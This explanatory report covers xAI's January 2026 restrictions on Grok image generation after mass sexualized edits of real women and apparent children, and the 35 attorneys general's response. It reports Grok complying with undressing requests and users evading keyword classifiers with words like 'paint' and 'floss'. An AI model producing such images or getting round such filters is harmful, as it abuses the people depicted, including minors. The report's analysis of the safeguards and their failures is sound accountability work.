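# xAI's January 2026 changes to Grok image generation, and why 35 attorneys general called them insufficient

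## Grok, X and the images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot that writes text and makes and edits images and video. It is made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which in January 2026 also owned X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. Around the New Year, very large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. By one estimate, Grok posted three million sexualized images in eleven days, many of them edits of real women's photographs and some showing children. xAI restricted the image tools in two steps, on 8–9 January and on 14 January. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states and territories, wrote to xAI that these restrictions were not enough and asked what more it would do.

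xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, Musk said the next name would be SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

### Where Grok makes images

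Users can get a picture out of Grok in several places. The differences between them matter, because xAI did not restrict them all alike.

Grok is most visible through its X account, @Grok. Anyone on X can tag the account in a post with a question or request, and Grok answers in a public reply, which can include an image. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that tagged the account between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image.

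Users can also open Grok from the navigation bar on X, which starts a conversation away from the public threads, according to X's help pages. In late December 2025 X added an "Edit Image" button to photographs on the site, including those posted by other people. A user could hover over a picture, click an icon in its lower right corner and type the change, and Grok returned the altered picture in seconds, as PetaPixel described in *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). X switched the button on for everyone, offered no way to opt out, and did not notify people when someone edited a photograph they had posted. Users could post edits as replies, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported, and a second button turned any photo into a short video.

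Grok also has a standalone app and website. Users must be at least 13, and those up to 17 need a parent's permission. xAI (2025) says that people can upload photos there for Grok to edit, and that a conversation stays private unless the user creates a link to share it. Outside researchers therefore see only what users choose to share. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), an update of 20 January, reported that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than those seen on X.

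Grok Imagine is the image and video generator that xAI launched in August 2025. People could use it in X, in the app and on the website from the start, according to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025). Its "spicy mode" generated adult content and appeared once a user had allowed such content in Grok's settings. In a letter of complaint to regulators, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted an xAI employee's post advertising that the mode "can do nudity". xAI did not offer the mode for photographs that users uploaded, but EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that signed the same letter, pointed out that the tool could still generate nude images resembling particular people. The edits that spread across X in January did not require spicy mode, and users could request them by typing a sentence under a photograph.

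### What the person in the photograph saw

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo to X that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day, among hundreds of likes, she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She told Reuters that she thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would refuse (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026). Soon, nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested there, more users asked for even more explicit versions.

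An undressing edit is an AI alteration of a real person's photograph that removes the clothes or swaps them for something revealing. A stranger on X needs no software or skill to get one, because the photograph is already in the thread and the request can be as short as "put her in a bikini". Programs that undress women had existed for years, but they were on niche websites and Telegram channels and usually took some effort or money to use, as Reuters noted. The @Grok account also distributed the edited image by replying under the woman's own post, where her friends and followers would look.

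Bouchaud found that 95% of posts tagging Grok's account were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. The 97.5% figure covers ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as image requests. In some threads, teenagers, most of them girls, posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request such as "depict me as a ballerina", and other users then had Grok put the same girl in a bikini or in a sexual pose.

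Grok did not fulfil every request. In ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 public attempts to have Grok put people, mostly young women, in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, for instance by showing a woman in her underwear but going no further. Most of the requests had vanished from X within 90 minutes, which makes a later manual count difficult.

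Hunter wrote in *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos* that the account did not produce full nudity but repeatedly dressed women in strings or dental floss. One of these women was Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk and was in a custody dispute with him. Users had made sexual images of her, one from a photograph taken when she was 14. She reported the posts to X, which deleted some and told her that others broke no rule.

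Two terms recur throughout the dispute. A *nonconsensual intimate image* (NCII) is an intimate picture of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. *Child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, and making, sharing or possessing it is a crime. The US Justice Department treats CSAM as a broader term for child pornography, according to the CBS News article *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*. Whether a woman in a dental-floss bikini counts as "intimate", or a child in swimwear as "sexual", depends on the statute. Researchers who counted the January pictures mostly used a looser label, *sexualized image*, which includes swimwear and suggestive poses and so covers many pictures that most laws don't prohibit.

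### From May 2025 to 8 January 2026

The practice was at least eight months old by then. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, first reported it for the news site 404 Media on 6 May 2025. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, had noticed that users who replied "remove her clothes" under a woman's photo got back a picture of her in lingerie or a bikini. The practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, according to Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. After the report, Grok began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. xAI could evidently make Grok refuse, at least for requests in that wording, but by the end of the year similar requests were working again.

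The launch of Grok Imagine in August drew further warnings. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, signed a letter about it, and the group's Tyler Johnston later told Reuters that the signatories had called the generator "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

Users were complaining about the new "Edit Image" button on 24 December, and on the 25th Musk promoted it with a video in which someone adds two children to a photograph of a couple. On 28 December Grok produced a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing, whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16. Many readers learned of this through an apology posted by the @Grok account, which news outlets quoted widely. Ars Technica reported in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) that a user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, and that xAI itself had published nothing. The apology and other @Grok posts saying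 that "we" were fixing the safeguards are machine-written, so they are weak evidence of what the company knew or intended.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket overlaid with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest in the editing function surged that day. The timing suggests that Musk's posts helped cause the surge. The new button alone doesn't explain it well, because the button had been available for most of the nine days before, when Grok's output was still modest. But word of what Grok would do was already spreading among users, and nobody has separated the effects.

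Musk's first public reactions were jokes. On 2 January he answered bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis and re-shared a picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI answered press questions with "Legacy Media Lies". The business, meanwhile, benefited from the attention. Hunter reported, using figures from the analytics firm Apptopia, that daily downloads of Grok rose 54% between the Friday and the Monday. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

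Governments abroad acted within days. French ministers reported X to prosecutors and the media regulator on 2 January, and India ordered the company to take corrective action and report back within 72 hours (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, said it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI. On 8 January, X began limiting the @Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026).

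### How many images

Two organisations tried to measure the whole surge, and both published on 22 January. Conger and colleagues took their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

The journalists ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images that contained women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. From this, the journalists estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. The Times calls this estimate conservative. It excludes men, but it also depends on the examined images being typical of all nine days.

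The other estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when CCDH's count appeared. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly from 29 December to 8 January, and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, in The Decoder, reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images, or 65% of the sample, and that 101 of these appeared to show children.

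From there the step to the totals is plain multiplication. CCDH's figures imply an unrounded total of about 4.62 million images, so each picture in the sample stands for about 231 on X:

- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of apparent children

CCDH gave the second figure as 23,338, which is more exact than a sample allows. When a random sample contains 101 cases of something rare, the standard error is about 10, the square root of 101. A 95% range runs from about 81 to 121 cases, and multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The same calculation gives the three million figure a margin of only about 30,000 either way.

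These ranges account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the AI tool or the difficulty of telling whether a person in an artificial picture is 17 or 19. Even the low end means thousands of sexualized pictures of apparent children in eleven days. Of the 101 in the sample, 29 were still public on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood.

The Times's 41% and CCDH's 65% differ partly because CCDH included men and children and counted any swimwear. Bouchaud analysed a separate sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. In that sample, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures suggest that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the Times figure. A manual check of 100 images supported the model's proportions. The results for children differ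 more. Bouchaud found 30 images of young or very young girls and women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different days and defined the category differently, but the 23,000 figure should be treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks reported about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed. CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted a narrower category, in only part of the output, on the day the surge began.

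For scale, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people until it closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The forum's figure counts all the videos it hosted at the time, while Grok's counts still images from nine days, but no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

Neither count shows how many images depicted a real person who had not agreed to it, which is the number that matters most to the legal argument. CCDH examined the images but not the prompts, so it counted a woman Grok had invented from a text description the same as an altered photo of a real person, as Engadget pointed out in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, which he chose to share, would also meet CCDH's definition. The Times's models likewise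 classified images only by their content.

In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualized. Because the group selected only abusive requests, its figures cannot show what share of all Grok's images was abusive. Taken with the ten minutes that Reuters watched and Bouchaud's finding that strangers did nearly all the tagging, they make it very likely that nonconsensual edits were a large part of the total, though this evidence does not establish a percentage.

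The number of victims is also unknown, since one woman might appear in a single image or in hundreds. Both counts cover only the public @Grok account on X. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse imagery, said people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Neither count includes such images unless they also passed through that account.

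### What a state attorney general can do

In the United States, much of the response fell to the states. An attorney general is the chief law officer of a state or territory, and in most states is elected by voters. An attorney general's mildest option is to send a company a letter. The letter has no legal force, but it sets out what the office believes the law requires, so the company cannot easily claim later that it did not know. The next step is an investigation, in which the office can generally use state consumer protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices, to demand documents and testimony before it files a case. It can then sue and ask a court to order the company to stop and to pay civil penalties. In many states, local prosecutors handle most criminal charges.

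Attorneys general often write jointly, but each can still decide alone whether to sue. In August 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups had already asked state and federal regulators to investigate Grok, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent Request for Investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). Companies can also sue attorneys general. Newcombe noted that X Corp. had sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in the spring of 2025 to overturn the state's law against deepfakes meant to sway elections.

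## What xAI changed in January 2026 and its case for the changes

X first responded officially to the images on Saturday 3 January and announced no change to Grok. The company's Safety account, where X announces policy, posted that X removes illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X did not apologize for what Grok could do and reminded users that they could lose their accounts over their prompts.

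xAI then changed the tool itself on 8 and 14 January, while regulators were pressing the company. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users (Ofcom, 2026). The first restriction took effect a day before that deadline. The second came two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and on the same day that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own.

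X and xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that they began investigating on 28 December 2025 and that X started its crisis protocol the same day. Their account appears in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a June report on whether the two firms had broken Canadian privacy law. That account is more detailed than the one X gave the public in January, and the two differ in ways that are relevant below.

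### The subscriber limit of 8–9 January

Until 8 January, anyone on X could get images from Grok for free, up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). That day xAI, working with X, limited image generation through the @Grok account to X Premium subscribers. By 9 January, NBC News reported, Grok was answering requests with the standard reply "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" and a link to a subscription page.

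The limit restricted who could request images but not what the images could show. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reported that a spokesperson for the British prime minister's office objected that X had merely turned a feature for making unlawful images into a "premium service". *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that other critics called the choice "insulting".

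The limit was also narrower than Grok's standard reply implied. NBC News found that the Grok tab inside X and the standalone app still made images without payment. The "Edit Image" button also stayed free. According to TechSpot (2026), it still worked on the desktop site, and X app users could reach the same function by pressing and holding a picture. Some outlets relied on Grok's reply, and eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reported that the vast majority of X users could no longer create images with Grok.

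The button's design helps explain why the limit on the @Grok account's replies did not affect it. As the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes, a user who clicked the button went to grok.com, where the standalone version of Grok made the edit. The user could then download the result or post it on X. The limit did stop users who had not paid from having Grok automatically publish an edit under a woman's own photograph, so they had to post it themselves.

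xAI told the Commissioner that it made a second change on 8 January, preventing the @Grok account from responding to prompts that would generate sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, including attempts to get around the safeguards. X did not announce this change at the time. xAI's claim is consistent with an NBC News review on the morning of 9 January, which found that the @Grok account appeared to have largely stopped producing sexualized images of identifiable people. A subscription requirement alone would not obviously have that effect, since paying users could have carried on as before. The "premium service" criticism was a fair reading of the only change X had made public, but it probably overstated what subscribers could still get from the @Grok account by then.

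### The announcement of 14 January

On the evening of Wednesday 14 January, X's Safety account announced a block on certain edits and a geoblock, which would switch off a function for users in particular places. It also confirmed the subscriber limit.

X said that "technological measures" now prevented people from using the @Grok account for the "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", such as bikinis. The block applied to every user, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) stressed that this included premium subscribers. News organisations took X's wording to mean edits that put real people into such clothing, which fits the complaints X was answering, though read literally it could refer to photographs of people already wearing bikinis.

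X then repeated that only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the @Grok account. This time it justified the limit as "an extra layer of protection" that would help hold accountable anyone who used the account to break the law or X's policies.

Under the geoblock, X would stop all users from generating "images of real people in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in jurisdictions "where it's illegal", as quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The geoblock covered both the @Grok account and what X called "Grok in X".

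The Record found the combination confusing. If Grok would no longer put real people in bikinis for anyone, it was unclear what remained for a geoblock to prevent. The two sentences can be reconciled, though X did not do so. The block covered *editing* images, and only through the @Grok account, while the geoblock covered *generating* them and also applied in the Grok tab. Someone who types a description of a famous actress in a bikini, without supplying a photograph, is generating an image. On this reading, the geoblock extended the restrictions to images made from text alone and to whatever people did in the Grok tab, but only where the law forbade the result, so both would remain possible elsewhere.

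The rest of the post restated existing policy. According to Bizz Buzz's summary, X said its safety rules still applied to all users, paying or not, and its teams were working to strengthen safeguards, remove illegal material quickly and suspend offending accounts. X also said it reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to the police "as necessary". The Decoder noted that X had not explained this phrase, and called it an ambiguous standard for something so serious.

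### Where each restriction applied

The table shows what the three restrictions covered, according to what X and Grok told users in January. xAI's older rules, including its bans on sexualizing children and on depicting people "in a pornographic manner", continued to apply everywhere, so the last column lists only what the new restrictions did not cover. "Revealing" means bikinis, underwear and similar clothing.

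| Where people use Grok | Subscriber limit (8–9 January) | Block on revealing edits of real people (14 January) | Geoblock on revealing images of real people (14 January) | What the new restrictions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account | Applies | Applies to all users | Applies | Subscribers could generate revealing images of real people from text, where legal |
| Grok in X: the Grok tab | Does not apply | Not mentioned | Applies | Anyone could edit or generate such images free, where legal |
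| Grok in X: the "Edit Image" button | Does not apply | Not mentioned | Unclear, since the edit took place at grok.com | Anyone could edit photographs free, where legal and perhaps elsewhere |
| The standalone app and website | Does not apply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Anyone could edit or generate such images free, in any country |

X placed all three restrictions on the @Grok account, the public channel that had caused the outcry, and none on the standalone app or website. The Washington Times (2026) described the block as a change to "the X version" of the chatbot.

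xAI later described a much broader change. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 14 January it extended the measures already in force on the @Grok account to Grok in X and to the standalone app and website, for all users. If that is right, every "not mentioned" in the table's block column should read "applies", and X left its most reassuring measure out of its own announcement.

The evidence from the following day favours the narrower, public version. On the morning of 15 January, the "Edit image" button, the website and the app were still open to free users, and a free account based in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis, according to the Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). Gizmodo got the standalone site to produce a picture of Musk in a bikini. xAI may have switched on new filters that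 worked badly, or it may still have been rolling them out. Either would reconcile its account with what reporters saw, but a user that day could not have told whether a new filter was in place.

### What X did not disclose

X described the block only as "technological measures." The operator of an image generator can screen the typed request, check the finished picture before the user sees it, or retrain the model so that it no longer makes such pictures. These methods fail in different ways. A filter on requests, for instance, misses an innocent-sounding phrase that leads to the same image.

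xAI told the Commissioner somewhat more. Even before the surge, it said, it had screened both requests and finished pictures. Some of its classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, looked for key words such as "child". It also checked material against lists of known abuse imagery, including the database of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. Users had got past these safeguards with seemingly innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". After the surge xAI "refined the classifiers", as the Commissioner puts it. The weakness of the older system is easy to see from this description. A list of words will not contain every euphemism, and a list of known images cannot match a picture that Grok has only just made. How the refined version does better is unknown, because xAI published neither a description of it nor an error rate.

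X also did not define the announcement's central terms. It did not explain how Grok determines whether a photograph shows a real person, which is hard to judge when Grok itself can generate lifelike people. It gave bikinis and underwear as examples of "revealing" clothing but did not say what else the term covers.

X published no list of geoblocked places either. TechSpot identified one, the United Kingdom, where X said it was complying with a law against creating nonconsensual deepfakes. A user there who asked for such a picture would get the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." Musk wrote that Grok obeys the laws of "any given country or state", which suggests that X might apply different settings in different American states, but X did not name any. An attorney general could not tell from the announcement whether X considered these images illegal in their state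 and therefore blocked them there.

As worded, the geoblock also leaves a gap because it applies according to where the user is. It protects a woman in London from users in Britain, but it does not stop a user in a country without a law against such images from making a picture of her in the Grok tab and posting it on X, although X might remove the picture afterwards.

### The case for the changes

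xAI and X never set out a single full defence of the January restrictions. The case has to be pieced together from the 14 January post, Musk's statements of the same day and what the companies later told the Canadian regulator. It is a stronger case than the mockery of early January would suggest.

X said it charged users to make them accountable. A free account can be anonymous, and its owner loses little if X suspends it. eWeek explained that subscribers have given X personal information and card details, so the company can identify them if they misuse the tool. Many of the abusive requests that filled X at the New Year were casual, and people may well hesitate to make such requests if a payment card links them to their real names. The argument fits the @Grok account reasonably well, but it is much weaker for Grok as a whole because people could avoid giving a card number by using the Grok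 tab or the standalone app. Outsiders could not see requests made through these free routes, while requests to the @Grok account were already public. xAI introduced payment limits in the standalone app only later.

X could point out that its block on revealing edits of real people also applied to paying users. This answers the "premium service" objection directly, at least on the @Grok account, where no subscription would buy such an edit. The block also went further than xAI's written rules, which banned pornographic depictions of people but did not mention swimwear. In principle, it even avoided the problem of establishing consent. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for checking whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit, and the Commissioner accepted that such checks might be impractical on a service like X. A rule against all revealing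 edits of real people needs no such check. It prevents some harmless uses, such as putting oneself in a bikini as Musk had done, but it also means nobody has to prove that they objected.

The argument for the geoblock is that X operates worldwide and laws on sexual images vary from place to place. If X applied the strictest country's rules everywhere, one government would in effect decide what adults in all the others could make. Musk said on 14 January that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", and that what is illegal depends on the country or state. The regulator Ofcom accepted part of this reasoning when it announced its investigation. It wrote that Britain's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see, and that platforms can protect people in the UK without doing so. Adjusting a service by location is thus a recognised way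 to comply with the law, but it makes protection depend on X's own reading of each law, which X did not publish.

xAI also wanted to keep a lawful business in adult content. Musk wrote that, with Grok's adult setting switched on, the chatbot was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", comparable to an R-rated film, and that the limits would vary by region, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*. On this view the company had no reason to withdraw its image generator altogether, because the wrong lies in using a real person's likeness and an invented adult has no privacy to lose. The distinction is sensible and many of the company's critics would accept it. It also means that everything depends on whether Grok can tell the two apart, including when the photograph shows a private individual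 whose face it has never encountered.

The rest of the defence was enforcement after the fact. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they ran "sweeps" of Grok's output and users' prompts from 28 December, with more in early January. X said it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some of them to the police. It retrained its safety staff and issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January, though it did not tell the Commissioner what was in them. The companies also maintained that users are primarily responsible for what they make.

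Few figures accompany these claims. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada. That is far fewer than the millions of images researchers had estimated, but it counts only posts that users in one country reported and that X judged to be CSAM or NCII. xAI said it had no reliable way to give such a breakdown for the standalone app and website, so it would have had difficulty showing that enforcement worked there.

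### Musk's statement about naked minors

Hours before the 14 January announcement, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." In the same statement, reproduced by TechRadar, he said that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses illegal requests. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, in which case "we fix the bug immediately". According to KSL's *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*, advocacy groups for women and children were calling on Apple and Google at the time to drop Grok from their app stores.

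Musk denied only that he knew of images of *naked* minors. TechRadar observed that he was arguing against a charge nobody had made. The main complaint about the @Grok account concerned children in bikinis and sexual poses, like the two girls in the picture of 28 December, and the existence of those pictures would not contradict his statement. His unawareness is also weak evidence about the standalone app, the subject of the Internet Watch Foundation's warning, because his company later admitted that it could not reliably count such material there.

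His account of the cause is only partly convincing. Some users surely did disguise their requests, as xAI said, but Reuters and others had recorded Grok fulfilling plain ones. The word "immediately" is even harder to accept. By the companies' own chronology, they learned of the problem on 28 December and took the first technical measures eleven days later, on 8 January. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada judged that response untimely. Most of the images that Conger and colleagues counted date from those eleven days.

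On the same day, Musk also invited X users to try to break Grok's image moderation and post their results in reply. He may have meant this as the kind of outside testing that security teams often request. But those teams do not usually ask testers to post results publicly when a successful attempt could be a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it.

### The support the case received

The best evidence for the restrictions is the change in what the @Grok account published. AI Forensics had earlier found people in minimal attire in 53% of Grok's images. When it repeated the study for 13–14 January, the figure was below 10%, and it concluded that X had put some safeguards in place.

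The proportion of revealing pictures fell by more than four-fifths, which points to a filter on content. A paywall would cut the number of pictures, but it would lower the proportion of revealing ones only if paying users asked for different things. Most or all of the fall came before X announced the block on the evening of the 14th, which supports xAI's claim that it began blocking such requests on the @Grok account on 8 January. Users may also have lost interest, or turned to the free routes once the public one became difficult, and the figures cannot separate these effects from the filter's.

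X's own figure is less favorable. In March it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The two figures measure different things, since a picture of someone in swimwear does not necessarily violate X's rules. As the Commissioner complained, X did not make clear how many violations there were before the reduction, so nobody can work out how many remained.

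British officials welcomed the announcement within a day. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, credited the Online Safety Act with having "given us the tools to hold X to account", according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. The European Commission was more reserved and promised to "carefully assess" whether the changes protected people in the EU. All three were responding to X's own account of the changes. Ofcom's update of 15 January begins "X has said", and a day left little time to verify that account.

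Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines on 16 January. All three later restored access. Those decisions are the strongest official support xAI could cite, because each government had to lift a measure already in force.

The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January. The country's cybercrime agency said Grok's operator had contacted it and said the platform "will no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that is a promise to end all image editing, which X had not announced anywhere. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) described a narrower pledge to block deepfakes and explicit content. The agency may have paraphrased loosely, or xAI may have offered the Philippine government more than it offered the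 public. Several agencies assessed the platform technically before the government restored access, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), and the cybercrime agency said it would keep monitoring the app.

In Malaysia, the communications ministry and the internet regulator met X representatives on 21 January to obtain commitments on prevention and compliance with Malaysian law. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that X then confirmed it had put the required measures in place, and that the regulator restored access on 23 January. The 35 American attorneys general sent their letter to xAI the same day.

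## Why the 35 attorneys general said the changes were not enough

Several of the attorneys general met xAI to discuss its response to the images before writing their letter of 23 January. In the letter, they thanked xAI for the meeting and accepted that it had put measures in place. But they doubted that those measures had solved the problem, and they argued that xAI also had to deal with the images Grok had already made.

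### Who signed

Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and William Tong of Connecticut, both Democrats, led the letter with Derek Brown of Utah and Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, both Republicans. Jackson and Brown had set up a bipartisan task force on AI in 2025, which first met the week before the letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). The signatories listed there come from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three territories: American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands.

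Republicans from Idaho, Kansas and Oklahoma signed the letter alongside Democrats from Illinois, New York and Washington. That makes it hard to explain as one party's campaign against Musk, who had defended himself by calling efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", as quoted in NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example* (2026).

Nineteen states, including Texas and Florida, did not sign the letter, but that doesn't mean they were satisfied with xAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign, but he had sent the company his own demand to stop a week earlier, which his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

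Letitia James of New York announced her part in the letter on Monday 26 January, three days after it went out. Some outlets described her as the leader, including UrbanMag in *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards* and Hoodline in *New York Attorney General Letitia James Spearheads Charge Against xAI* (2026). James said only that she was "joining" her colleagues, as quoted in Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026). The mistake is easy to make because each office's announcement put its own attorney general first.

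Pennsylvania Attorney General Sunday attended the meeting with xAI and co-wrote the letter afterwards, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). He said that the company's willingness to meet had "encouraged" him and that he hoped further talks would bring lasting changes. The meeting covered xAI's efforts to prevent the images, remove them and report offenders to the police, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (2026), a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye. The states' announcements don't mention any promises xAI made at the meeting. The attorneys general had therefore recently heard the company's explanation when they wrote the letter, and they still had doubts.

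### What they said about the January changes

In their letter, the attorneys general noted xAI's claim that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. They responded cautiously, writing that they were "concerned that these efforts may not have completely solved the issues". CNHI, a newspaper group, quoted the passage at length. The attorneys general then called on xAI to take "all available additional steps" to protect the public.

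Many of the signatories' offices published nearly the same account of the letter. In *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026), for instance, the Connecticut office conceded that xAI's "limited measures" appeared to have reduced the volume of the images, but asked for assurance that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". The states were asking xAI to show that the measures worked, rather than claiming that they had failed.

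The attorneys general had reasons to ask for each of those assurances. xAI had disclosed so little about its filter that they could judge its effectiveness only from the company's claims and reporters' outside tests. The refusals Grok began in May 2025 had not lasted to the end of the year, and the day after the January block, reporters still got revealing pictures outside the @Grok account. CalMatters (2026) reported that Bonta, who had demanded an immediate stop, said he appreciated xAI's steps but that their impact was unclear.

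The attorneys general were concerned about more than the public @Grok account. Their concern covered nonconsensual imagery "wherever it is made or found", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026), so fixing that account would not have answered it. Some of xAI's defenders thought the matter closed. *EU Launches New Probe Into X Over Grok*, an article by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, complained that European regulators were pressing on although X users could no longer get Grok to make the pictures that had caused the controversy. That claim may have been largely true of the public @Grok account by then.

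Individual attorneys general were blunter in their own statements than in their joint letter. James said she was "deeply disturbed" by reports of the images. She said xAI "claims that it has made changes" but "more must be done" to ensure that Grok was not creating child sex abuse material and other nonconsensual images.

"More must be done" is a flat judgment, while in the joint letter the attorneys general raise a concern that the problem "may" remain. Her announcement went further, presenting them as stating that the recent changes do not sufficiently protect users. MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026) summarised this by calling the changes "not enough". Caribbean Life's account of the announcement also lacks the concession, found in other states' releases, that the volume had probably fallen. "Insufficient" is still a fair one-word description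 of the letter because its signatories asked for more, though they had not declared the January restrictions a failure.

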